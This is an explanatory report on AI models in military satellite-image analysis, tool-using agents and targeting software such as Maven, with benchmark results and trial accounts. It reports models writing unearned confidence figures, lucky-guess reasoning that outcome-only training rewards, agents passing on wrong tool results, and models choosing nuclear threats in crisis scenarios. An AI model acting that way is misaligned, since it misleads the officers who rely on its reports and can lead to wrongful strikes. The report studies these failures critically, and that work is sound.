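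The table compares general models with models trained on overhead images. The locating columns give average overlap, and the counting column gives the share of answers that were exactly right. GeoSolver is the researchers' own model.

| Model | Type | Locating, DIOR-RSVG | Locating, RSVG | Counting, DOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General, commercial | 9% | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General, commercial | 11% | 2% | 29% |
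| ChatGPT-5 | General, commercial | 8% | 1% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | General, open | 39% | 19% | 30% |
| GeoChat | Overhead | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| VHM | Overhead | 50% | 6% | 33% |
| GeoSolver | Overhead | 76% | 27% | 46% |

GeoSolver leads partly because it was trained on similar images. Its developers used other images from DIOR-RSVG and DOTA but none from RSVG, where its overlap falls to 27 percent. Its lead in naming whole scenes, such as a harbour or a car park, was also larger on collections that had supplied some of its training images. It beat ChatGPT-5 by 14 and 23 percentage points on two such collections, and by 1 to 4 points on three others. On one of those three, ChatGPT-5 scored so high that there was little room to beat it.

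The other overhead-trained models have no consistent advantage over general ones. Among general models, ChatGPT-5 counted better than GeoChat and VHM on DOTA, and GLM-4.1V-Thinking located objects better than both on RSVG. Most overhead-trained models are general models given further training on overhead images and text, because building a new model from scratch costs too much for most laboratories, according to *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). An army that did this with pictures of its own region might get much better answers there but little improvement elsewhere.

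### Recognising military sites

The largest of these tests on military subjects is *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from China's National University of Defense Technology and its partners. The team collected 10,738 satellite images of places such as ports, barracks, airfields and launch sites in 24 countries, and tested 43 multimodal models. Most questions have four answer choices. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

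| Model | Counting | Locating | Use of a facility | Civilian, military or dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 15 | 64 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 26 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59 | 0 | 67 | 87 |
| Grok 4.1 | 52 | 13 | 35 | 41 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 56 | 0 | 49 | 76 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 42 | 0 | 27 | 97 |

In the last column, Phi-3-Vision, a small model that did poorly on almost everything else, scores very high on telling military sites from civilian ones. Lai and colleagues take high scores on this task as a strength of current models, but a simpler explanation is that the images all come from military scenes. If "military" is nearly always the right answer, a model that gives it every time will score close to 100 percent. Such a model would rank first on this benchmark, but it would be dangerous in use because it would label twelve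 tankers on a road as military whether or not they were. A fair test would need about as many images of similar-looking civilian depots, ports and airfields as of military sites.

Identifying a facility's use, such as logistics or training, is closer to the question about the tankers. Gemini 3 Flash did best on this task, with 67 percent. The average for all 43 models was 29 percent, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers.

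The models that scored zero for locating could probably find at least some objects. Qwen3-VL-8B also scored zero here, but its accuracy on questions about spatial relations rose by 10.5 points when Deng and colleagues calculated directions from boxes it had drawn. Boxes in random places wouldn't have helped. The zeros more likely arose because some models write coordinates in a different format from the one the benchmark expected. The same problem may have lowered some of the commercial models' scores in GeoSolver's tests.

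GPT-5.4's result also calls for caution because the model may have had an advantage on descriptions in its own style. Lai and colleagues used it to draft many of the questions and answers, as well as the descriptions for the locating task, which people then checked.

These scores also go out of date quickly. On this benchmark, the locating score of OpenAI's models rose from 15 percent with GPT-4o to 50 percent with GPT-5.4, so the overlap of under 15 percent that GeoSolver's developers measured for ChatGPT-5 may no longer describe the best commercial models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are the newest commercial models in any of these tests, and all three makers have since released newer ones. Grok 4.1 had the lowest average of the five commercial models, but Maven users may have a different version of Grok.

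### Describing vehicles in radar images

Radar images are harder for people to interpret than photographs, so a model that could describe them in words would be useful. Ramirez and colleagues, who also turned the SMART programme's labels into training questions, further trained LLaVA-NeXT on MSTAR, a set of 1990s radar images of parked vehicles. They used 3,112 images for training and 2,778 for testing. The images showed eleven kinds of object, including tanks, a bulldozer, a ZIL-131 truck and a plain geometric test shape.

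The best version of the model named 98.16 percent of the objects correctly. The researchers chose it from several versions saved during training because it scored highest on the test images, and they warn that this score may not carry over to new data. The five versions saved after the model had seen all the training images once scored between 92.6 and 98.2 percent, with an average of 95.8. In a second experiment, the model had to write a caption such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank", and it got an average of 97.7 percent right over three training runs.

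As usual with MSTAR, the training and test images were very similar, and even showed the same individual vehicle for each type. The results therefore show only that the model can recognise those eleven objects again, not that it can recognise another T-72 on different ground.

By the end of training, the model had begun to produce names for vehicle types that don't exist, such as "D-72" and "DMP-28". It generates a name in fragments and predicts each one separately, so it can join the start of one name to the end of another. A detector with a fixed set of classes can't make this error, although it can still choose the wrong class.

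The model most often confused two armoured vehicles, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. The researchers had used a particular software tool to convert only the images of these two vehicles. They suspect the model learned to recognise marks left by image compression, or some peculiarity of the site where the radar recorded the images.

When the model misidentified a vehicle, it almost always wrote the wrong vehicle's caption word for word. When the researchers asked whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, it usually repeated a caption. Ramirez and colleagues blame overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it handles anything else badly. They also point out that once the model has guessed the vehicle's name, the rest of the caption is trivial to predict. The word "tracked" in a caption therefore gives an analyst no independent evidence that the vehicle is a T-72.

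### Why a fluent explanation proves little

A model asked about the tankers might write that the drivers have spaced the trucks out to limit damage from an attack. This may accurately describe the picture, but the model could also have produced it from the words "tankers" and "front line" in the question, because its training text includes many accounts of military convoys.

Sun and colleagues describe "lucky guesses", in which a model draws a box in the wrong place but still arrives at the right count. For example, a model counting tanker trucks might mark eleven trucks and a shed and correctly report twelve. Training that rewards only the final answer encourages this, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful count. To address this, they added a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. In one example, the first model reported an aircraft that wasn't there at its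 fifth step, and the second model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.23.

Scores for written descriptions are even weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues explain that testers usually measure how closely a description resembles a reference text, because many different descriptions can be right. On the RRS-10K benchmark, DeepSeek-OCR, a model designed for reading documents, scored 89 percent on this measure, almost the same as GPT-4o's 90, but DeepSeek-OCR answered fewer than 5 percent of the other questions correctly. Its description score did not reflect this failure, part of which may come from not answering in the required format.

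A better check is for an analyst to edit the tanker trucks out of the image and ask the same question again. If the model still explains why the tankers have gathered, its explanation didn't depend on the image showing them. If the explanation disappears, the tankers in the image affected the original answer, though the stated reason for their presence could still be wrong.

The wording of the question also affects accuracy. In RRS-10K, Lai and colleagues asked models about facilities that were not in the image, and GPT-5.4 answered correctly 89 percent of the time and Qwen models up to 99 percent. But in GeoScope's tests, models reported objects in empty views when asked how many there were. "Are there any tankers here?" is therefore probably a safer first question than "How many tankers are there?", and much safer than "Why has the enemy parked tankers here?"

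### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model asked how sure it is may reply "90 percent", but it generates this figure in the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure does not measure anything in the image. Testers could check the model's calibration as they do for a detector, but the tests described above did not compare the models' answers with any confidence they stated. In tests on ordinary text questions, language models have often claimed more confidence than their accuracy justified, and there is little reason to expect them to do better when identifying trucks a few pixels long.

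Asking another model to check the answer may not help either. Sun and colleagues had GeoSolver produce 32 answers to each question and compared ways of choosing one. On counting questions, taking the most common answer gave 59 percent accuracy, while letting Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, judge the answers gave 50 percent. The researchers' own checker, trained on about two million examples of sound and faulty reasoning about overhead images, reached 74 percent, but it had an advantage because its training examples resembled the test questions.

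A single confidence figure is also ambiguous. If a model outputs 90 percent confidence that twelve fuel tankers are supplying an armoured brigade, the figure could refer to the number of trucks, their type or their purpose. An analyst would need a separate figure for each claim, and a record of how often earlier claims with similar figures had proved correct.

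## How agents use detection tools and pass on their errors

A major reason to use agents with overhead imagery is that a language model that counts tanker trucks badly can have a detector count them instead. The final answer then depends on the detector's output, which most agents accept without checking.

### One run on the tankers

Most of these agents work in a loop called ReAct. The language model writes a call to a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to a record, and the model reads the record before writing the next call. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a call. *Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a formula in which each action depends only on the task and the record so far. A wrong number in the record can therefore affect every later step.

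Suppose an officer asks, "Is there a fuel point on this road?" The image has 30 cm pixels and shows the twelve tankers, with a fuel depot farther along the road.

| Step | What the agent does | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Turns the question into a search for tanker trucks in one image | It searches for storage tanks, or picks last week's image |
| Plan | Decides to count the trucks, find the nearest depot and measure the distance | No step checks who uses the depot |
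| Detector call | Sends the detector the image, a class name, a threshold and the pixel size | The call is malformed, goes to the wrong tool or has a wrong setting |
| Returned count | Adds "9 tanker trucks" to the record | The detector has merged neighbouring trucks |
| Map lookup | Gets the depot's position | The depot closed years ago |
| Distance calculation | Multiplies 4,000 pixels by 0.3 m to get 1.2 km | With an assumed pixel size of 1 m, the result is 4 km |
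| Written answer | Reports nine tankers 1.2 km from a depot, "consistent with a military refuelling point" | The text misstates a result, or adds a purpose that no tool measured |

The wording of the request can cause the first error. In *RemoteAgent*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a policymaker might ask a system to "find areas with severe deforestation", while the software needs an exact class and format. An officer who asks about "tanks" near a road could mean armoured vehicles, storage tanks or tanker trucks. If the agent searches for storage tanks and correctly finds none, the officer still doesn't know whether there are trucks. Yao and colleagues trained a model to answer simple requests itself and send those that need exact outlines to specialist tools. A language model wrote the vague requests in their test, so the test is a weak guide to how officers phrase theirs.

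Some errors in the table are easy to notice, such as a malformed call, which usually produces an error message and lets the agent try again. A wrong pixel size is harder to spot because a result of 4 km looks as plausible as 1.2 km. A simple rule could still catch it. With 1 m pixels, a truck 40 pixels long would be 40 m long, far too long for an ordinary tanker.

### Malformed calls and wrong tools

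In *TerraLogic* (2026), Yan, Mou and colleagues wrote 545 tasks on optical, radar and infrared images, such as assessing hazards and measuring how roads or fields break up a forest. They built an agent called HieraPlan to attempt the tasks and ran it with twelve language models. With GPT-4o, 42 percent of the errors were malformed tool calls, 41 percent were mistakes in interpreting the images, 13 percent were faulty reasoning, and 4 percent came from choosing the wrong tool or giving it invalid settings. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, that last type made up 37 percent of the errors. These are shares of each model's errors, so a small share doesn't mean a type of error is rare.

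Filling in the arguments was the hardest part of using a tool. GPT-4o chose the right tool 72 percent of the time but got the arguments right only 24 percent. It also did much worse on longer tasks. It correctly answered 35 percent of tasks that combined recognition, geometry and measurement, but only 10 percent of those that needed four or more tool calls. The tanker run needs three calls, like most TerraLogic tasks.

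*Agentic AI in Remote Sensing* (Alipour Talemi, Boone and Afghah, 2026) describes similar problems across several other benchmarks. Agents ignored the conditions a tool needs to work, called unsuitable tools and repeated calls that had already failed. The models in TerraLogic date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably write fewer malformed calls, but a well-formed call can still return a wrong result.

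### Wrong results from tools that ran normally

In *RSure-Agent*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 1,229 runs, one for each task in the civilian benchmarks TerraLogic, EarthBench and ThinkGeo. EarthBench, from Feng and colleagues, has 248 tasks, which include monitoring temperatures and take an average of 5.4 steps. ThinkGeo, from Shabbir, Munir and colleagues (2025), has 436 tasks on satellite and aerial images. Some involve counting vehicles or measuring the distances between them, and the questions don't specify which of 14 tools the agent should use.

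Liu and colleagues compared the tool observations with expert solutions and correct answers, and defined three rates:

- The dependence rate is the share of all tasks in which the agent used at least one tool observation in its later reasoning.
- The error rate is the share of those tasks with at least one wrong tool observation, even though the tool finished and reported no fault.
- The propagation rate is the share of tasks with a wrong observation in which the agent adopted it and gave a wrong final answer that matched it.

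| | EarthBench | ThinkGeo | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and language model | Earth-Agent, GPT-5 | ThinkGeo-Agent, GPT-4o | HieraPlan, GPT-4o |
| Dependence rate | 88.7% | 91.7% | 88.1% |
| Error rate | 22.7% | 41.3% | 39.8% |
| Propagation rate | 82.0% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| All three multiplied | 16.5% | 34.7% | 32.7% |

The last row is the share of all tasks that this kind of error spoiled. For EarthBench, 0.887 × 0.227 × 0.820 gives about 17 percent (41 of 248 tasks). For ThinkGeo, the same calculation gives about 35 percent (151 of 436 tasks). ThinkGeo is the better guide to the tankers because its tasks are more like counting trucks and measuring distances.

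In one run, the agent had to measure the area of some small vehicles. The tool that outlined them included a swimming pool and returned 507 square metres instead of about 34. The tool ran normally, so software that checks only for crashes and error messages would have missed the mistake.

The agents would have failed some of the tasks affected by wrong tool observations even if the observations had been correct, because they often failed for other reasons. ThinkGeo-Agent's published accuracy is only about 10 percent. If the agents' published accuracies apply to these runs, wrong tool observations account for 38 to 48 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark. The share on TerraLogic is 44 percent, close to the 41 percent of GPT-4o's errors that Yan and colleagues attribute to interpreting the images.

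These runs used GPT-4o and GPT-5 with civilian tools. Military systems may use other models, better detectors and stricter checks, so their rates could be quite different. But a newer model alone does not seem to solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues ran their own basic agent with GPT-5, the propagation rate was between 93 and 97 percent on all three benchmarks.

Even reliable tools can produce many wrong answers when an agent uses several in a row. *TerraAgent* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chain of five steps, each with a 5 percent chance of error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

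### Crowded rows and wrong scales

Huang and colleagues also examined the errors their system still made, and two types are relevant to the tankers. In dense groups of small objects, such as parked cars or boats, the detector merged neighbours and the count came out too low. The same could happen with twelve tankers parked side by side with 2 m gaps. The system could detect that two results disagreed, but it couldn't recover the right number.

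The other mistake came from assuming the wrong resolution. TerraAgent sorts images by pixel size into three groups (10 m, 1 m and 0.3 m) and shows the language model solved examples from images of similar resolution. When it put a 0.3 m image in the 1 m group, the examples looked similar but had the wrong scale. This was rare but led to confident errors.

The paper doesn't report how often each type of mistake occurred. Its overall scores also need caution because the text gives a lead of 1.59 percentage points over the strongest earlier system on one test, but the results table shows 1.11. The mistakes are plausible because other researchers have found the same weakness in counting crowded objects.

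### Making tools return evidence

RSure-Agent, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, checks each tool observation before adding it to the agent's record. Each tool must return evidence of its work along with its result. A detector, for example, returns its threshold, the image resolution, the boxes it drew and their confidence scores. If the data are too poor, the tool must report this instead of giving an estimate.

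The system also has a record of how well each tool did on similar tasks. To build it, the researchers ran 1,200 other tasks with GPT-4o and logged 10,795 tool calls. A tool's reliability score is the number of successful calls plus one, divided by the total number of calls plus two. A tool that succeeded in all 8 of its calls would score 0.9, because eight successes are too few to justify a perfect score. The object detection tool scored 0.93 on counting tasks, while the tool for comparing two images scored 0.32 on detecting changes.

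These scores are rough because each call is scored by whether the agent got the whole task right. A detector that found nine of twelve tankers would get credit if the question was only whether any tankers were there. A detector that found all twelve would get no credit if the agent later made an arithmetic mistake.

The check has two stages. An ordinary program first confirms that the tool ran, that the required evidence is there, and that the call doesn't repeat an earlier one. A verifier then examines the image, the evidence and the reliability score. The verifier is the same language model as the agent, but it starts without the agent's earlier reasoning. It can accept the result, reject it or ask for more evidence. If it asks for more, the agent may make up to three further calls, within a limit of ten for the whole task. The agent then writes its final answer using only the accepted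 results.

In the tanker run, the verifier might detect that three of the nine boxes each cover two trucks. It would then request more evidence, and the agent could run the detector again on a closer crop.

The table compares this system with the researchers' basic agent, which has no verifier or reliability scores. Both used GPT-5, so the basic agent's propagation rates differ from those of the three agents above.

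| | EarthBench | ThinkGeo | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation rate without checks | 95.5% | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| Propagation rate with checks | 69.6% | 71.2% | 75.5% |
| Correct answers without checks | 64.9% | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Correct answers with checks | 68.1% | 23.6% | 31.4% |

With the checks, propagation fell by 21 to 26 percentage points, but wrong observations still led to wrong answers in about seven out of ten affected tasks. The rates with and without the checks also cover different sets of tasks, because the checks change which calls the agent makes and therefore which tasks contain a wrong observation.

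The gain in correct answers was much smaller, at 8 more tasks on EarthBench, 11 on ThinkGeo and 27 on TerraLogic. Chance could explain much of the EarthBench gain, but scores rose on all three benchmarks, and the verifier improved them even without the reliability scores. On EarthBench, the checks raised the average time per question only from 460 to 477 seconds, though they increased the amount of text the model processed by 19 percent.

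In 520 tasks, the verifier asked for more evidence and later accepted a result, but the agent still answered only 246 of them correctly. Even with an accepted count of twelve tankers, the agent can choose the wrong depot or misinterpret the distance. The method also depends on tools that return more than a final answer. If a supplier's detector returns only "9 tanker trucks", the verifier has no boxes to compare with the image.

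### When a second tool is an independent check

An agent can also check a result by running another tool. As with a second image, this helps only if the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Two detectors trained on the same labelled images may be wrong about nearly the same set of trucks, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a detection is correct.

Whether a check is independent also depends on which error it is meant to catch. To check the count of nine, the agent could measure the total area the trucks cover. A tanker 12 m long and 2.5 m wide covers 30 square metres, so a total of 360 square metres suggests twelve trucks, not nine. But both tools use the same image, so neither would reveal that the image is a week old or that the trucks are decoys, whereas a drone flight or a patrol's report could.

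The distance tool can't check the detector's identifications because it uses the position the detector supplied. If the detector mistakes a row of sheds for tanker trucks, the tool will correctly calculate the distance from the sheds to the depot. An officer may find the answer more convincing because it includes a precise distance, but the distance is not evidence that the objects are trucks.

RSure-Agent's verifier is only partly independent of the agent. It doesn't receive the agent's earlier reasoning, so a paragraph about an armoured brigade can't influence it, and it can detect that an outline covers a swimming pool. But the same language model acts as both agent and verifier, so if it can't distinguish a water truck from a fuel tanker, it will probably miss that mistake when checking.

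Huang and colleagues automate the test of editing the trucks out of an image and asking again. Their software hides the part of the image that an answer cites. They report that their system still answered 22 percent of questions correctly with that evidence hidden, compared with 46 percent without their methods. Those correct answers probably did not rely on the hidden evidence.

More checks don't always help. On one test, Huang and colleagues' system scored 42.8 percent with no repeated checks, 46.3 percent with up to two rounds and 45.5 percent with up to four. They attribute the decline to noise from repeated tool calls, although a drop of less than one point on a test of 690 questions could be due to chance.

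### When an agent should not answer

An agent should abstain when its tools can't supply the evidence the question requires. If the image has 3 m pixels, no detector setting will produce a reliable count of parked tankers. If the officer asks who owns the fuel, neither the detector nor the distance tool can provide the answer. The agent should also abstain when two tools disagree, the disagreement would change the answer, and it can't resolve the disagreement.

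Benchmarks often penalise agents for abstaining. In one EarthBench task, the agent had to find the average surface temperature of the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the images covered only June to August. RSure-Agent detected the gap, tried another method and found that it lacked the data for that too. It still had to choose one of the listed answers, and the one it picked, the closest to its three-month average, was wrong. Tuning an agent to such scores gives it no incentive to abstain, since only a guess can be marked correct. Alipour Talemi and colleagues point to GeoBenchX, a benchmark that includes unsolvable questions, as one way to test whether agents recognise their limits.

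Abstaining too readily can also reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues varied how strongly an answer had to depend on the image before their system accepted it. A moderate requirement raised accuracy on one test from 92.1 to 93.4 percent, but a much stricter one reached only 92.3 percent because the system also rejected correct answers. As with a detector's threshold, how strict the requirement should be depends on whether the answer could lead to a strike or only to a drone flight.

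An agent can also answer part of a question and abstain on the rest. For the tankers, it could report that there are nine to twelve trucks, give the distance to the depot, and state that it has no evidence of what they carry or for whom. The officer then knows which facts are missing, which would not be clear from "insufficient evidence" alone.

An agent also needs to report a failed search differently from a search that found nothing. RSure-Agent's tools return separate codes for the two, and under its instructions, failed or poor evidence never means that an object is absent. Without that distinction, an agent whose detector crashed could tell the officer that there are no tankers on the road.

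## How a system turns an interpretation into recommended actions

Once an officer accepts that the twelve tankers are a military refuelling point, software can help choose a response. A ranking algorithm compares the aircraft, guns and drones that could attack the trucks, while a language model writes possible courses of action. The Maven Smart System includes both tools, which fail in different ways.

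### Ranking weapons for a chosen target

The user first selects a target on the map. CSIS explains that Maven then proposes and ranks units that could strike it, and that the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said the proposals also cover the line of attack and the munition.

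Neither account gives Maven's formula, but a simple ranking system could remove any unit that is out of range or has the wrong munition, then score and sort the rest. In the invented example below, the lowest score is best. The time score is the number of minutes until the strike, and the combined score adds a tenth of a point for each percent of fuel used.

| Unit | Minutes to strike | Fuel used | Time score | Combined score |
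|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 6 | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| Fighter jet | 10 | 40% | 10 | 14 |
| Armed drone | 12 | 5% | 12 | 12.5 |

Counting fuel moves the jet from second place to third. The rocket launcher comes first on both scores, even if its rockets would endanger more people beside the road than the drone's missile would. The scores reflect that danger only if the developers include it in the calculation.

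An algorithm like this always gives the same ranking for the same inputs, so testers can check it thoroughly. Its mistakes come mostly from old data, missing factors, or weights that don't match the commander's priorities.

### Drafting courses of action in words

A language model starts from a written request, the interpretation, and any documents or tool results the system supplies. Sean Batir, the former Maven technology chief at NGA, told Katrina Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list several tools for this work. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's data and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code.

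A language model can propose responses that a weapon ranking leaves out, such as asking the local water authority whether it sent the trucks. But the model can also propose a unit that isn't available, or give different answers to the same request. An agent can combine the two methods by calling the ranking algorithm and then writing up the result.

### The demonstrations of 2023 and 2026

In a video of Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform released in 2023, an operator watching Eastern Europe receives an alert about military equipment in a field 30 km from friendly forces. The operator asks which enemy units are in the region and requests a new image with a resolution of one metre or better, according to AI News. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which relays a Wired report on Palantir's demonstrations, describes the assistant guessing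 from patterns of equipment that the unit is likely an armoured battalion.

The operator then sends a Reaper drone, whose pictures show a T-80 tank, Vice reported. The operator asks the assistant for three courses of action "to target this enemy equipment", and it suggests a fighter jet, long-range artillery, or infantry with shoulder-launched missiles. A commander chooses the infantry, and the system plans their route to the tank and helps organise the jamming of its communications.

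The scenario in the video was fictional. *Battlefield Chat*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. CSIS describes the video as an illustration of planned capabilities, so it shows what Palantir wanted to build but is not evidence that those capabilities worked in 2023.

The video also uses an easy case, because a T-80 near friendly troops is plainly a military vehicle. The operator would still need to know whose it was, since both armies in Ukraine use that model. A drone flight over the tankers, by contrast, might not make their purpose any clearer.

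At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Stanley demonstrated software that US forces already had. After a user turns something on the map into a detection, the same screen offers units that could strike it. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on live sensor feeds. Stanley said people used to move detections between eight or nine systems by hand. That was slow, but it may also have given someone a chance to notice a mistake. Like the 2020 test on a decommissioned tank, the demonstration shows only that the steps connect.

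Palantir says customers can automate more of the sequence. In an example a company representative gave in May 2026, the software sends the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, said that a person remains involved and that each military decides how much to automate within the law.

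### What is known about use in the Iran war

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These are totals for the whole campaign, so they don't show how many strikes followed a recommendation from the software.

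Claude's part in the campaign is harder to establish. Fortune (2026) reported early in the war that the Pentagon had confirmed that Claude Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model line, was key to preparing the first attack. "Preparing" could mean anything from summarising documents to proposing weapons. The Pentagon used the model mainly through Palantir, whose chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026) a week after that report, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs."

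In the most specific account, Klare writes that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets of a chosen type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system could read damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare doesn't attribute this to an official or a document. If it is accurate, the software was also helping to decide what to attack, a more important decision than whether to use a jet or a rocket launcher. None of these accounts covers how often commanders rejected proposals or how many proposals were wrong.

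ChatGPT and Grok have since replaced Claude in Maven, according to the Pentagon. Google has also agreed to supply its models on classified networks, but that alone doesn't mean Maven uses them.

### What a recommendation takes for granted

If the twelve tankers carried milk, the rocket launcher would still rank first because it could still hit them in six minutes. The ranking would be correct about which unit could strike soonest, but the strike would be a disaster.

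A written request can contain the same assumption. In Palantir's video, the words "target this enemy equipment" label the equipment as the enemy's and call for an attack. All three of the model's proposals were attacks. The same model might have suggested watching the trucks if the request had been "What are these trucks, and what should we do next?"

"Keep watching" also doesn't fit into a list that ranks weapons, because it has no munition and no time-to-strike. Software could rank drones for a closer look, but that would be a separate list with different measures. In the video, the operator chose to look first and asked for attack options afterwards, so the system never compared the two. An officer who opens a list of three strikes may choose the best of them without considering whether any strike is better than waiting.

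### What an hour of watching is worth

One way to compare striking with waiting is to count the bad outcomes each would produce over many similar cases. In the earlier invented example, tankers on a supply road with an independently reported escort had a 68 percent chance of being a military refuelling point. Out of 100 such groups, 68 would be refuelling points and 32 would be something else.

Suppose the penalty is 100 points for striking the wrong group, 30 for missing a real refuelling point, and 5 for hitting one an hour late. If a drone watches each group for an hour, it sees an army vehicle take fuel at 48 of the 68 refuelling points and at 1 of the 32 other stops.

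| Response | Wrong strikes | Refuelling points missed | Refuelling points hit late | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 32 | 0 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Leave them alone | 0 | 68 | 0 | 2,040 |
| Watch for an hour, then strike only if an army vehicle takes fuel | 1 | 20 | 48 | 940 |

Watching has by far the lowest penalty, even though it misses 20 refuelling points. The trucks could leave before the strike, but even if half of the 48 groups did, watching would carry a penalty of 1,540 points, less than half the penalty for striking at once.

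Watching first is worth the delay only if what the drone shows could change the decision. Suppose 95 of the 100 groups were refuelling points. The drone would show no army vehicle at about 28 of these and at the 5 other stops. Leaving all of these groups alone would carry a penalty of 840 points, while striking them an hour late would carry a penalty of 640. The commander would therefore strike whatever the drone showed, and watching would only delay the strikes.

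The calculation leaves out what the law requires, and it depends on someone's judgement of how bad each outcome would be. Anyone who thinks killing a dozen civilian drivers is far worse than missing three refuelling points has even more reason to watch.

Drones are scarce, and a drone watching the tankers can't protect troops elsewhere. A useful list of options would therefore include the drawbacks of watching as well as those of a strike. It would also include which drone observations would change the recommendation.

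### The US Air Force's planning trials

Much of the public evidence on machine-made plans comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week trial, software developers worked alongside the crews who direct air battles. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first trial, held in Las Vegas in April 2025. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that the software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

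That summer, DASH 2 tested the choice of a weapon for an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team took part. In September, DASH 3 involved American, Canadian and British operators and required broader plans, such as how to move aircraft from a damaged base or protect a drifting ship.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Plans in about 19 minutes |
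| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Plans in under a minute |
| Share of workable plans | Software "on par" with people; 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool; 48% for people |

On these figures, the DASH 2 software produced plans 400 times as fast as people. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a commander could read. Checking the plans also takes up much of the time saved. If a person needed one minute to check each plan, a set of ten would take about ten minutes instead of eight seconds.

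Official accounts of DASH 2 disagree about how good the software's recommendations were. The department said in its release that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the trials, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Such an error is easy to miss because the weapon would be suitable on a clear day. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to account for factors like cloud.

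The large gap in the DASH 3 result is between the best of several tools and the people's overall result. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the trials, also told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the people under stress. They had about 20 pages of new material to absorb and an hour to solve problems outside their usual training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and reworked the written briefings so that its software could process them. Planners working on familiar problems would probably score well above 48 percent, and a tool that had to use raw wartime data might score below 97 percent.

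Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The software's high score in DASH 3 is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake General Claude described after DASH 2.

The organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output). First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting a course of action is one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out.

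None of these scores measures whether the target was right. A plan is "viable and tactically valid" if it could achieve its aim with the available forces, so a workable plan for destroying twelve milk tankers could pass. The trials continued in 2026 and included the Space Force. After a two-week event that year, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results again suggested much faster decisions, but that the analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes the latest trial, in which a Space Force officer led the mixed crew. These trials would be much more informative about strikes if they included some cases in which the correct answer is not to attack.

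### Whether language models favour escalation

If language models tend to prefer force, their lists of options could push commanders towards strikes. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of this tendency in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 nuclear crisis scenarios and varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording. They put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

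In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers.

The answers also changed when the researchers repeated a question with the options in a different order. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Part of this variation may come from randomness that the researchers' settings left in the models' output.

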